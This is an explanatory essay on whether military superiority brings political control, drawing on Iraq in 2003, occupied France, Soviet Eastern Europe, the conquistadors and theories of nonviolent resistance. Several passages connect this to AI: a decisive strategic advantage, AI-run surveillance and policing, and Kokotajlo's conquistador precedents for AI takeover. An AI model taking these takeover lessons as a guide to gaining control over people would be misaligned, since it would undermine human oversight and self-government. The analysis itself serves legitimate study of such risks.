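# Whether military superiority translates into political control over other societies

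## What military superiority is, and what counts as political control

Military superiority is the ability to defeat another society's organised armed forces with losses one is willing to accept. Political control is the ability to decide what another society does. Superiority has only sometimes brought control, though conquerors have generally expected it to, and political scientists, historians and soldiers still argue about when it does. The debate covers empires, military occupations, wars against insurgents and governments installed by foreign powers. It has recently come to matter to people who write about artificial intelligence, some of whom expect one state to gain a lead that no other could counter.

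### Iraq in 2003

Within weeks of invading Iraq, the United States and its allies had shown their military superiority but did not have political control. They attacked in March 2003 and, according to *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak* (Hosmer, 2007), brought down Saddam Hussein's regime in less than three weeks with relatively few casualties of their own.

American officials expected the rest to be easier. According to *After Saddam* (2008), by Bensahel, Oliker, Crane and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, Washington planned to cut its force to between 30,000 and 40,000 troops by the autumn and let Iraqi exiles take over a state whose ministries and police would still be working. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the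 deputy secretary of defense, called this "wildly off the mark" (Edelstein, *Occupational Hazards*, 2004), and found it hard to conceive that stabilising Iraq could take more troops than defeating its army.

When the regime fell, the police and the army went home. Looters stripped the ministries of computers, telephones and desks, and fires destroyed many of the records. In May the Coalition Provisional Authority, led by L. Paul Bremer, took over with the full powers of an occupier. This American-led body governed Iraq for the next thirteen months. Bremer dissolved the Iraqi armed forces and barred full members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public employment, which put an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 civil servants out of work. In July he appointed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis and asked it to start on a constitution, which he wanted in place before elections.

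Ayatollah Ali Sistani, one of the country's most influential Shi'ite clerics, had already issued a religious ruling that Iraqis must elect both their leaders and the drafters of the constitution. Sistani held no office, commanded no troops and refused to meet Bremer. The occupiers spent months trying to get around him, at one point proposing that provincial caucuses choose a transitional government. In January 2004 the Governing Council, with American backing, asked the United Nations for help with the electoral process, and in February the occupiers dropped the caucus plan. The interim government that took over on 28 June 2004 had a president whom the Americans had reportedly not wanted, because Bremer's own appointees on the Governing Council had blocked their candidate. The Americans did get the prime minister they preferred, Iyad Allawi, and their troops kept the right to mount offensive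 operations. But the government they had planned for never took office, and their victory over the Iraqi army had not prevented a growing insurgency.

### Brute force and coercion

The definition of military superiority given above is deliberately narrow. It concerns organised forces, so the insurgents of 2004 do not count against American superiority in 2003. It takes account of losses and expense, since a state that could win but will not accept them poses little threat. It excludes the ability to destroy on its own. During the Cold War the economist Thomas Schelling assumed that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia, but thought it virtually impossible for it to conquer Russia and use its economy except by threatening disaster.

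That exception rests on a distinction that underlies much of the later debate. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling separates taking what you want from making someone give it to you. The first is brute force, which can be used to take, hold, expel, disarm or kill, and which works against an enemy's strength without needing his consent. The second is coercion, which works on his choices by threatening harm he can avoid by complying. The same act can be either one. In Schelling's example, hunting down and exterminating the Comanches was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion.

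Brute force can therefore "only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A policeman can knock a suspect unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, he uses a painful hold that he eases as long as the suspect keeps walking. Almost everything a conqueror wants, other than empty land or a dead enemy, requires someone on the other side to do something.

Coercion has demands of its own. The ruler has to know what the victim values, the victim has to know what the ruler wants, and he has to believe that obeying will spare him. Obeying must also cost him less than the threatened harm. One can write this as an inequality. Let c be the cost of obeying, h the harm the ruler can inflict, p the chance of suffering that harm after disobeying, and q the chance of suffering it anyway after obeying. A person who weighs only these costs obeys when

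c < (p − q) × h

Schelling describes in words the simple case, in which the disobedient are always punished and the obedient never are, so p is 1 and q is 0. The general case is more useful for understanding conquered countries. Military superiority raises h, but it does much less to raise p − q, which depends on finding out who disobeyed and leaving everyone else alone. The ruler's enemies can also raise c. Gunmen in Baghdad killed Aqila al-Hashimi, a member of the Governing Council, in September 2003, and assassins killed Izzedin Salim, who then held the council's rotating presidency, the following May. After that, any Iraqi whom the Americans asked for help had to consider the risk of being killed for giving it. The inequality also leaves out a good deal, especially anger and religious duty, and some people will not obey however high h is.

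It also matters whom the ruler is trying to coerce. Schelling observes that German bombs in 1940 were meant to frighten Londoners, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency because they made people late for work. In Iraq, the invaders removed the country's top decision-makers by brute force, but they still faced millions of people who could each decide whether to show up for work or stay at home.

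*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that officers associate the word "coercion" with blackmail and that few of them see killing and dying as a form of communication. That may help explain why armies plan much more carefully for battle than for what follows. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, wrote that he wanted Washington to look after "the day after" while he looked after "the day of".

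### Five levels of control

"Control" can mean anything from stopping a country building one kind of weapon to rewriting its constitution, and people who disagree about whether force produces control often have different things in mind. It helps to separate five levels:

- Denial: the other society may not do some particular thing. Its people have only to refrain. Where the forbidden thing depends on a target that bombs can reach, such as a reactor or an air force, the outside power can settle the matter by brute force.
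- Extraction: they hand over resources. Somebody has to mine, harvest, load or pay. After the Franco-Prussian War German troops held six French departments until France paid an indemnity, and it was the French who had to find the money.
- Policy alignment: their government follows the outside power's wishes. Its officials have to make decisions on the outsider's behalf, month after month, including on matters that nobody foresaw, and they have to keep their own public in line while they do it.
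- Administration: the outside power governs them directly. Clerks, police, judges and engineers take its orders every day, and ordinary people bring it their taxes, their disputes and what they know.
- Transformation: the outside power remakes their institutions. People have to run the new courts, parties and armies roughly as intended, and go on doing so after the foreign soldiers have left.

The order is not strict. A conqueror who empties a central bank's vaults can extract a great deal without requiring anyone's cooperation, and a farmer may find a pliant government in the capital easier to bear than a grain levy. Each level does, however, require more initiative from the ruled than the one before. A ruler can state a prohibition in a sentence, but he cannot list in advance everything a competent police chief must do, so he cannot fully specify the threat that would make the chief do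 it.

The American aims in Iraq ranged from the bottom of this list to the top. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the aims were to end Saddam's regime, eliminate weapons of mass destruction, drive out terrorist networks and prepare a rapid transition to representative government. Brute force could end the regime, but representative government required the cooperation of Iraqis. In *Power play*, a University of Georgia news release on her research, the political scientist Patricia Sullivan similarly says that overthrowing Saddam was much easier than building support for the government that replaced him.

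Edelstein makes a related distinction between two kinds of occupation. "Security occupations", such as the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War, aim to stop a country from becoming a threat without changing its political system, which this report calls denial. "Comprehensive occupations", such as those of Germany and Japan after 1945, also try to build a particular political system and a productive economy, which is transformation. He adds that both kinds of occupier would ideally like to leave behind a friendly country, so even security occupiers tend to hope for policy alignment.

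### Compliance, cooperation and legitimacy

Passive compliance means not doing what the ruler forbids, while active cooperation means doing what the ruler needs done, such as working, informing, paying or administering. Denial requires only passive compliance, but administration and transformation require a great deal of active cooperation, at least as long as people do the work.

Compliance and political control are easy to confuse from outside. Denmark came through the Second World War virtually unharmed by European standards, yet, as Schelling points out, violence made the Danes submit. Quiet streets show that people are complying, but not whether the tax office works. Arrest figures also mislead, because success means many prisoners if a ruler uses jail to confine people, but few if he uses it as a threat.

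Cooperation is also harder to extort because it is harder to tell when someone is withholding it. A ruler can easily see that someone has broken a curfew, but a policeman who deliberately patrols the wrong street or misplaces a file looks much like one who is merely slow or unlucky. The gap between p and q is therefore narrower for cooperation, where the ruler most needs it to be wide. The occupiers of Iraq could recruit, train and pay new Iraqi units, but when they sent some of them into action inside the country, soldiers refused to fight or deserted.

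Legitimacy is the belief among the ruled that the ruler has a right to their obedience. People often cooperate without it, for wages, from fear, or to get ahead of a rival. Members of the Governing Council worked with the Americans while many Iraqis denied that an appointed body had any right to represent them, and a poll that October found that most Iraqis did not know the council existed. Sistani had legitimacy but no means of enforcement, and he got more of what he wanted than the council did. Still, legitimacy does not guarantee order. The insurgents kept fighting even though 68 percent of Iraqis expressed confidence in the leaders of the new interim government in a poll at the end of June 2004, which the RAND researchers cite.

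### Occupation, annexation, colonial rule and clients

Edelstein defines occupation as the temporary control of a territory by another state that claims no right to permanent sovereignty over it. The occupier must intend from the start to leave, though it need not name a date. In annexation, a state permanently acquires territory and incorporates it into its homeland. Colonial rule may end some day, but the colonial power does not clearly intend at the outset to end it, and is often willing to stay indefinitely while it speaks of preparing the colony for independence. Edelstein does not count short interventions as occupations, such as the American ones in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, because the intervening power exerted little political control.

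Defining occupation by the occupier's intentions produces some odd results. American rule in the Philippines after 1898 counts as an occupation, although Edelstein grants that others would call it colonial. German rule in wartime France does not, because Germany meant to keep control of the country, and Japanese rule in much of Southeast Asia is excluded for similar reasons. His cases therefore may not represent conquest in general, since they leave out conquerors who meant to stay, some of them exceptionally brutal.

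An outside power can also control a society without governing it directly. A client government keeps its formal sovereignty but follows an outside power on the matters that power cares about. Informal empire is a wider and more lasting arrangement in which a state controls other societies through clients, trade, finance and threats, without annexing them. The Soviet Union kept considerable control over the states of the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance in Eastern Europe, throughout the Cold War. Edelstein excludes these states from his set of occupations, partly because he found it hard to date the end of such an occupation to any year but 1989.

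A government's legal status is a poor guide to how much another state controls it. Before Allawi took office, he considered declaring a state of emergency after the handover. American officials replied that only the United States, as head of the multinational forces, could impose one, and members of his government backed away. At least on security, his government was acting like a client of the United States even though it was about to become sovereign.

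### Where the views part

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its advantage is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. The advantage may be military or economic, for example if the country that leads in AI outgrows all the others combined.

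An old question about conquest has come back, partly because "domination" could refer to any of the five levels. It has also come back because AI might let one state defeat every other, and might then do the surveillance, paperwork and policing for which conquerors have had to rely on people.

Whether it would matter depends partly on whether force ends resistance. Some writers think that conquerors fail because they hold back, and that a large enough h would end resistance. Others think that harsh punishment falls on the wrong people and makes new enemies. Writers also disagree about whether a ruler can use machines to replace the soldiers who enforce his orders, the officials who carry them out and the informants who report disobedience. A population that refuses to help loses most of its leverage if machines can do all of that work, but if they can do only part of it, whoever does the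 rest has leverage. The answer also depends on how much control the victor wants. A state that wants only to keep its rivals from building a certain weapon may need little beyond superiority and a means of inspection. In 2003 the Americans wanted a stable and representative Iraq, which required Iraqis to work in the ministries, join the police and accept the result of a vote.

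## The view that overwhelming force brings control

Some writers think that conquerors fail because they hold back. They can point to a general argument about why people rarely rebel, and to some conquests that were remarkably profitable. If they are right, a ruler can keep control without being liked or accepted.

### Why people obey a ruler they hate

Suppose most people in an occupied country want the occupier gone and could drive him out if enough of them rose together. Each would enjoy the freedom whether or not he had fought for it. But anyone who fights risks his life, so everyone has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem.

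In the inequality given earlier, this problem lowers c, the cost of obeying, and leaves the expected punishment, (p − q) × h, as it was. For a would-be rebel, the main cost of obeying is the lost chance of freedom. But that cost is not the whole value of freedom to him, B. It is B multiplied by ε, the chance that his joining the revolt would decide the outcome. He obeys when

ε × B < (p − q) × h

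A person who values freedom as much as his life, and who would be executed if caught rebelling, stays at home whenever joining a rebellion raises his risk of execution by more than it raises the rebellion's chance of success. In a country of millions, one person's joining might raise that chance by one in a hundred thousand. If the police catch and hang one rebel in a hundred and leave everyone else alone, the extra risk is a thousand times larger than it needs to be to keep him at home.

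This helps explain how hated governments can last for decades, but it does not apply to every kind of disobedience. A farmer who hides grain from the tax collector keeps it whether or not anyone joins him, so ε does not affect his decision. The collective action problem therefore protects a ruler much better against uprisings than against tax evasion, slow work and black markets. The protection against uprisings can also fail suddenly. Police can hunt down only so many rebels, so p falls as more people join, and someone who expects a mass revolt may find joining fairly safe.

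### What Germany took from France

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) makes the best-known historical case that conquest can be profitable. It argues that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can suppress popular resistance. Most scholars of international relations at the time believed that nationalism had made advanced countries unprofitable to conquer, because the occupier would spend heavily on fighting resistance while strikes and sabotage reduced what it could take.

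He also argued that economic development makes a society easier to exploit. A rich country has more to take, its economy gives the occupier more ways to apply pressure, and its people have stronger motives to collaborate. For example, a peasant household that grows its own food can hold out for some time, but a steelworks needs coal, credit and orders, and its workers need wages and rations. An occupier who controls the railways and the fuel supply can therefore put pressure on the plant and its workers at once.

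France between 1940 and 1944 is the leading example. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, put French payments to Germany at 19.5 percent of GDP in 1940, about 37 percent in each of the next two years, 55.5 percent in 1943 and 27.9 percent in 1944. The 1940 and 1944 figures cover only part of a year's occupation. The percentages are somewhat too high because official GDP left out a large black market, but they also leave out loot and uncompensated requisitions. In total, France paid 111 percent of its annual pre-war GDP, compared with about 25 percent of a year's GDP for the indemnity that Germany imposed after the Franco-Prussian War.

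Liberman found that France supplied about half of the income that Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, but that Germany took more from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway relative to the size of their economies. The historian Alan Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the countries it occupied equalled 40 percent of what it raised through its own taxes.

German officials demanded 400 million francs a day from occupied France, far more than the occupation cost, and set an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least 50 percent. The Bank of France credited the francs to a German account, so German officials did not collect the money from French households. They used it to buy French goods. The Vichy government, which kept control of economic policy, then had to stop the new money from causing runaway inflation. It froze wages, controlled prices, rationed goods and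 pressed banks to buy its bonds. Short-term government bonds rose from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 percent by the end of 1943.

German force was only part of the reason for this cooperation. Germany had defeated the French army, and every negotiation took place under the threat of something worse. But Vichy's officials also had their own reasons. Yves Bouthillier, the finance minister, believed that an accommodating French government would be less of a burden than direct German rule, and he wanted France to have a healthy economy and a place in the new European order after the war. French leaders also cooperated partly because they expected Germany to win. According to *Currying Maximum Favor*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the same research, they expected Britain to surrender soon in 1941 and handed over more money and manpower than the armistice required.

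The Germans ran into more trouble when they demanded people as well as money. In February 1943 Vichy introduced compulsory labour service under German pressure, and that year about 1.4 million French workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. The labour draft made fleeing to the hills the safer choice for some Frenchmen, and Occhino and colleagues note that it convinced many to join the resistance.

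Liberman could fairly reply that Allied armies, not the resistance, ended the occupation. He writes that without them, and with a loyal German army, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today". Four years of occupation is too short to show whether he is right. The French economy shrank quickly under the burden of occupation. Liberman attributes the decline in occupied Western Europe to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance, but whatever the cause, a conqueror cannot take half of a shrinking output indefinitely.

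Eastern Europe is a different problem for the view that force brings control. The Germans were far more brutal there than in the west, yet Liberman finds that West Europeans contributed much more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians did. Poverty explains some of the gap, since a poor country has less to give. But Liberman also mentions West Europeans' apparent willingness to go on collaborating, and Germany gave most Slavs very little reason to collaborate. In terms of the inequality, German killing in the east made obedience less attractive by raising q, the chance of suffering harm even after obeying.

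### Japan, the Soviet Union and the countries that fought hardest

Liberman's other cases are the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989. He concedes that conquest did not bring significant gains in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and says this was because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. That explanation needs a measure of ruthlessness that does not depend on how much the occupiers extracted, because otherwise no case could count against the theory.

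The Japanese and Soviet empires lasted long enough to counter the complaint that Liberman's examples of successful conquest were brief. He thinks a conqueror can mobilise a modern society intensively for a short time or "farm" it for a long one, and he counts Japan's empire as profitable. Japan ruled Korea for 35 years and lost it because other great powers defeated Japan in war, not because Koreans drove the Japanese out.

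The Soviet case gives this view weaker support. Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that Moscow took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but says it got very little from the other countries it occupied and was later paying them. He cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet gross national product in 1980, and that 64 percent of this spending went to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

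Liberman answers that these countries spent more on their own armed forces than they received in subsidies, so Moscow still came out ahead. This argument holds only if their armies were useful to Moscow. Brooks doubts that Czechoslovak, Hungarian or Polish troops would have been loyal in a war, and Liberman admits that their reliability is hard to judge. Moscow had to send in large forces only three times, which Liberman takes as a sign that most Soviet troops in the region were not there to keep order. Brooks thinks that their presence, along with the subsidies, may be why the region stayed quiet. *The Empire Strikes Back*, an article from the 1980s, likewise describes Moscow as holding both a stick and a carrot, and argues that the bloc turned from an asset into a liability. Brooks has the stronger argument about money, but an empire can lose money and still control its members' governments,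 as the Soviet Union did for four decades.

Brooks also objects to how Liberman chose his cases. Liberman studied only countries where the conqueror won and held enough territory to try to exploit it. A population that will make great sacrifices is harder to conquer, so the most stubborn societies tend to be missing from the sample. Germany overran France in 1940 but failed to invade Britain, and whatever made the British hard to invade might also have made them hard to exploit. This matters for any state strong enough to defeat everyone, because it would have to rule the stubborn societies too.

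Another criticism matters less as the conqueror's lead over other states grows. In a hostile review for Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev objects that Liberman counts only the costs and benefits within the conquered country. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japanese expansion led to war with the United States. Liberman acknowledges such costs but sets them aside because he wants to know whether the conquered can make conquest unprofitable by themselves. A state with a decisive advantage over all others combined would not have to fear a coalition against it, so his narrower question is the right one for that state.

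Conquest may also be less profitable today. Brooks argues that firms in the richest countries now spread production across borders, rely on alliances with foreign firms, can move investment abroad more easily and depend more on knowledge. An army that seizes one country's factories may therefore capture only part of a supply chain. His arguments are deductive, with no recent conquest of an advanced economy to test them on. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer even states whose wealth is easy to extract. Part of their answer is that a productive country gives up more for every asset it diverts to conquest. If so, the rarity of conquest today does not show that it would fail, because strong states may have better uses for their resources.

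### The conquistadors

Germany was fighting neighbours broadly similar to it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) looks at conquerors who began with almost nothing. Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from AI, was arguing against the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In 1520 the inhabitants rebelled, and the Spaniards escaped with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of revolt against the Aztecs, and Cortés captured the capital the following year.

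Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for these victories but cannot fully explain them. Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs, but Spaniards still died in battle, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. In several of Afonso's battles, the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest.

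A few months later Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them to fight the next one. He also offers a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, meaning a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This fits the collective action problem well, because holding out alone is dangerous for anyone who expects his neighbours to obey the newcomer.

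In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. By the definition used here, the Spaniards alone had no military superiority over the Aztecs, since they could not defeat them without unbearable losses. They gained it by first using political influence to recruit Tlaxcalans and others. This undermines the simplest reading of the conquest, in which a technologically superior force wins and then takes control.

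One participant in the discussion cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* as evidence that native peoples were divided and hostile to one another, and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were using Cortés as well as serving him. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that early European expansion did not rest on military superiority, and that Europeans depended on local partners and often deferred to strong Asian rulers.

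Disease is the other common explanation. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had begun his conquest, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. These are good answers about the battles but less convincing about the centuries of rule that followed. He accepts that disease may have helped the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate Mexico after 1521. Later epidemics greatly reduced the native population, so the Spaniards ruled a much smaller and weaker society than the one they had invaded.

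### How much control the conquerors had

These conquests are better evidence that force can extract wealth than that it can govern people or remake their institutions. Conquerors can evidently take a great deal from a society they barely understand, provided that people who do understand it collect the wealth for them. Germany got its money through a French finance ministry. The Spaniards, who at first did not speak the local languages, left most native power structures in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Within a generation they were sending home enough wealth to cause inflation in Spain.

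Afonso had the more limited aim of holding ports and keeping others from trading through them. This mostly required denying others access, which a small force with good ships could do without governing the hinterland.

Policy alignment was less secure. Vichy cooperated as long as its leaders expected Germany to win. Cortés controlled the Aztec capital through the emperor for less than a year. In Peru, the Spaniards installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements. The Soviet Union kept its allies aligned for much longer, but with a permanent garrison and large subsidies.

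Japan governed Korea directly, so administration by force is possible. In the Americas, establishing such rule took far longer than the initial conquest. The Spaniards secured Peru only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and in Mexico they relied on local elites long after Tenochtitlan fell. They eventually transformed both societies, but this took generations and came after epidemics had killed much of the population.

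## The view that rulers depend on the cooperation of the ruled

Germany got its money from France through French officials, and the Spaniards collected tribute in Mexico through local elites. Some writers think every ruler depends on others in this way, because other people have to do almost everything he wants done. If these writers are right, the ruled can bring him down by stopping work.

### From La Boétie to Sharp

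Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in about 1548. He asked why a million people obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands. His answer was that the subjects themselves supply the tyrant's spies, his soldiers and the crops he takes. He argued that they could therefore free themselves without attacking him. In Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation, he tells them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

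La Boétie thought a tyrant stayed in power mainly through a chain of people with something to gain, not through his guards. He remarked that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and finances, until almost as many people benefit from the tyranny as would like to be free of it. This explains tyranny fairly well, but it weakens his advice to stop serving the tyrant, since people who profit from a ruler have good reason to go on serving him.

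La Boétie conceded that a nation defeated in war obeys because it must. He thought the next generation would obey out of habit, having known nothing else. If so, a conqueror strong enough to hold on through the early decades can rely less on force afterward.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay that became her book *On Violence*. She used "power" to mean what people have when they act together. Power in this sense depends on how many people take part, while violence depends on weapons. She argued that a gun can produce instant obedience and break up any group, but cannot create a group that acts together.

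Arendt pointed out that governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, and that revolutions have succeeded anyway. The advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey orders. During the Hungarian Revolution the weapons changed hands within hours. Slave-owners were always outnumbered, and she thought they kept control more through solidarity with one another than through superior means of coercion. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only an army of robot soldiers could change this, which might let a single man kill whomever he pleased.

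Arendt thought foreign occupation came closest to violence without power. The occupier immediately looks for a "Quisling", a local collaborator named after the Norwegian who served the Germans, because he has no supporters in the country. Arendt thought this kind of rule was difficult but possible. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she wrote, the result would have been "massacre and submission". But she also admired the Danes, as Richard Bernstein notes in *Violence*, and cited their response to the deportation of Jews as an example of effective nonviolent protest. The Danes submitted to Germany on most matters, as Schelling said, but refused to help with the deportation.

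Part of Arendt's claim is true by definition, since she uses "power" only for what people do together and by consent. The rest is too strong, because conquered people often belong to working organisations that a conqueror can sometimes redirect. The French finance ministry and the Bank of France existed before the German army's victory, which changed whom they worked for. Her point applies better to a conqueror who needs institutions that do not exist, or who has dissolved the old ones, as Bremer did with the Iraqi army.

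Her account of terror is also persuasive. She called terror the best safeguard against insurrection because it isolates people until nobody can organise. But she thought Stalin's officials relaxed his system because they expected terror to paralyse the country. In the terms used here, terror secured passive compliance but was destroying active cooperation.

Gene Sharp, an American who wrote widely on nonviolent action, turned the argument into a method for resisters. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he lists six sources of a ruler's power:

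- authority, meaning how far people accept his right to rule
- the number of people who obey and help him
- their skills and knowledge
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
- property, money, transport and other material resources
- sanctions, meaning the punishments he can inflict

All six depend on cooperation, including the last, because a ruler needs people to carry out arrests. Sharp adds that rulers need more help the more extensive and detailed their control is, which fits the five levels of control. He also insists that refusal has to be organised. Where people have no churches, unions, parties or other bodies of their own, a ruler can deal with them "one by one".

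Sharp means his theory to cover foreign rulers as well as domestic ones, but a foreign ruler can bring much of what he needs from home. His soldiers, their pay and even their food may come from a country whose people still cooperate with him. La Boétie noted that bad kings hire foreign troops because they dare not arm the people they have wronged, and a conqueror's troops are already foreign to the people he rules. The conquered can then withhold only what he wants from them in particular, which may be a great deal if he wants their taxes or their technicians, but is almost nothing if he wants their land without them on it.

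The sociologist Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, objects that the theory divides people too neatly into rulers and subjects. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), he points out that almost everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who might strike differ in pay, skill and ethnicity, and some of them owe the regime favours. He also thinks that technology affects who is able to refuse, since a community that feeds and shelters itself can hold out longer. Liberman makes the same point from the conqueror's side, arguing that industrial societies are easier to exploit.

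Martin thinks the theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor. A foreign occupier usually fits that description, at least at first. The division between oppressor and oppressed becomes less clear as the occupier hires local police and clerks. The historian Ronald Robinson centred a theory of empire on the bargains such people made with foreign rulers.

### Nationalism and competent foreigners

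Nationalism is the belief that a people should govern itself. Nationalists object to foreign rule even when it provides good roads and honest courts. Nationalism also makes resistance easier to organise, because people who share little else can agree that the foreigners should leave.

The sociologist Michael Hechter accepts that most people think this way, but he doubts that resentment of alien rule is inevitable. His chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, in the book *Alien Rule* (2013), defines alien rule as the government of a culturally distinct group by people from another group. Rulers all over the world have governed such groups indirectly, through those groups' own leaders, and scholars usually explain this by saying that people prefer rulers of their own kind. Hechter argues in the book that foreigners can nevertheless become legitimate if they govern effectively and fairly. He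 takes effective government to mean an expanding economy and public services that suit the local culture.

His definition is broad enough to cover corporations, families and university departments, and one chapter concerns departments that a university has placed under an outsider. Professors' acceptance of an unwelcome new chairman is weak evidence about conquered countries, because the professors have not been defeated in a war and can look for jobs elsewhere.

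The opposite view, that foreign rulers lack legitimacy, is common but also has little research behind it, according to *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016), which Hechter co-authored. This view is hard to test outside a laboratory because foreign rulers tend to arrive together with war, requisitions and unemployment, and people may resent those things more than the rulers' nationality.

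If Hechter is right, some conquerors can win acceptance by ruling fairly and effectively, but this limits how much they can take. Germany could not have taken so much from France and also given the French an expanding economy. Such rule makes more sense for a conqueror who wants a friendly government or new institutions than for one who wants money.

### Why resistance can stay small or spread

A simple model shows how grievances and punishment interact. Let g be a person's grievance, measured by what he would gain from an act of resistance whether or not the ruler fell. He might keep the grain he owed in tax, for example, or have the satisfaction of defying people he hates. Let p be his chance of punishment and s its severity. He resists when

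g > p × s

This is the earlier inequality reversed, with g replacing what people lose by obeying and s replacing the harm. Here q is 0 because the ruler is assumed to leave obedient people alone.

Because the chance of being punished, p, falls as more people resist, the same threat can deter a small revolt but fail to deter a large one. Suppose the ruler has enough police, courts and prisons to punish 10,000 people a year, and the severity of the punishment, s, is 10. If 20,000 people resist, each has a 0.5 chance of punishment and an expected punishment of 5. If 200,000 resist, the chance falls to 0.05 and the expected punishment to 0.5.

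Suppose that 20,000 people hate the ruler so much that they will resist even if punishment is certain, with a g of 12. Another 180,000 are moderately aggrieved, with a g of 1, and everyone else has a g below 0.5. So 20,000 people have a g above 5, and 200,000 have a g above 0.5.

With the same people, opinions and police, this country can settle at either 20,000 resisters or 200,000. A moderately aggrieved person, whose grievance is 1, stays at home when there are 20,000 resisters because his expected punishment is 5. When there are 200,000, he keeps resisting because his expected punishment is only 0.5.

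The tipping point is 100,000 resisters, where the expected punishment equals 1. If a protest draws 60,000 people, the moderates among them will find the risk too high and go home, but if it draws 120,000, the rest of the moderates will join. This is why rulers care so much about meetings, newspapers and anything else that lets people learn how many others are angry. La Boétie's advice overlooks that someone who resolves to serve no more is freed at once only if a great many others resolve the same thing on the same day.

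The ruler can prevent the larger uprising if he can punish more than 20,000 people a year, because the expected punishment would then exceed 1 even with 200,000 resisters, and the moderates would give up. Doubling his capacity has the same effect as doubling the severity of punishment, as long as harsher punishment does not increase people's grievances. People who predict that AI surveillance would secure a ruler's hold mostly expect it to keep p high however many people resist.

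The model assumes that the ruler can always punish 10,000 people, but La Boétie, Arendt and Sharp would say that this capacity also depends on cooperation. If half the police stay at home, he can punish only 5,000 people and the tipping point falls to 50,000. If he can punish fewer than 2,000, the 20,000 committed resisters are enough by themselves to bring the moderates out. A revolt that persuades policemen to go home is therefore self-reinforcing. A foreign ruler is partly protected from this if the police come from his own country.

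More seriously, the model omits active cooperation and explains only passive compliance. It covers acts that the police can recognise, such as marching or refusing to pay a tax, but not deliberate slow work, which is hard to detect even when few people do it. The model also gives all resisters equal weight, though a few hundred signalmen can do more damage to an occupier than many thousands of marchers.

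### The record of nonviolent campaigns

The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth made the best-known attempt to measure what withdrawing cooperation can achieve. Their data set covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. More than a hundred of the campaigns were nonviolent. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they report that 53 percent of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

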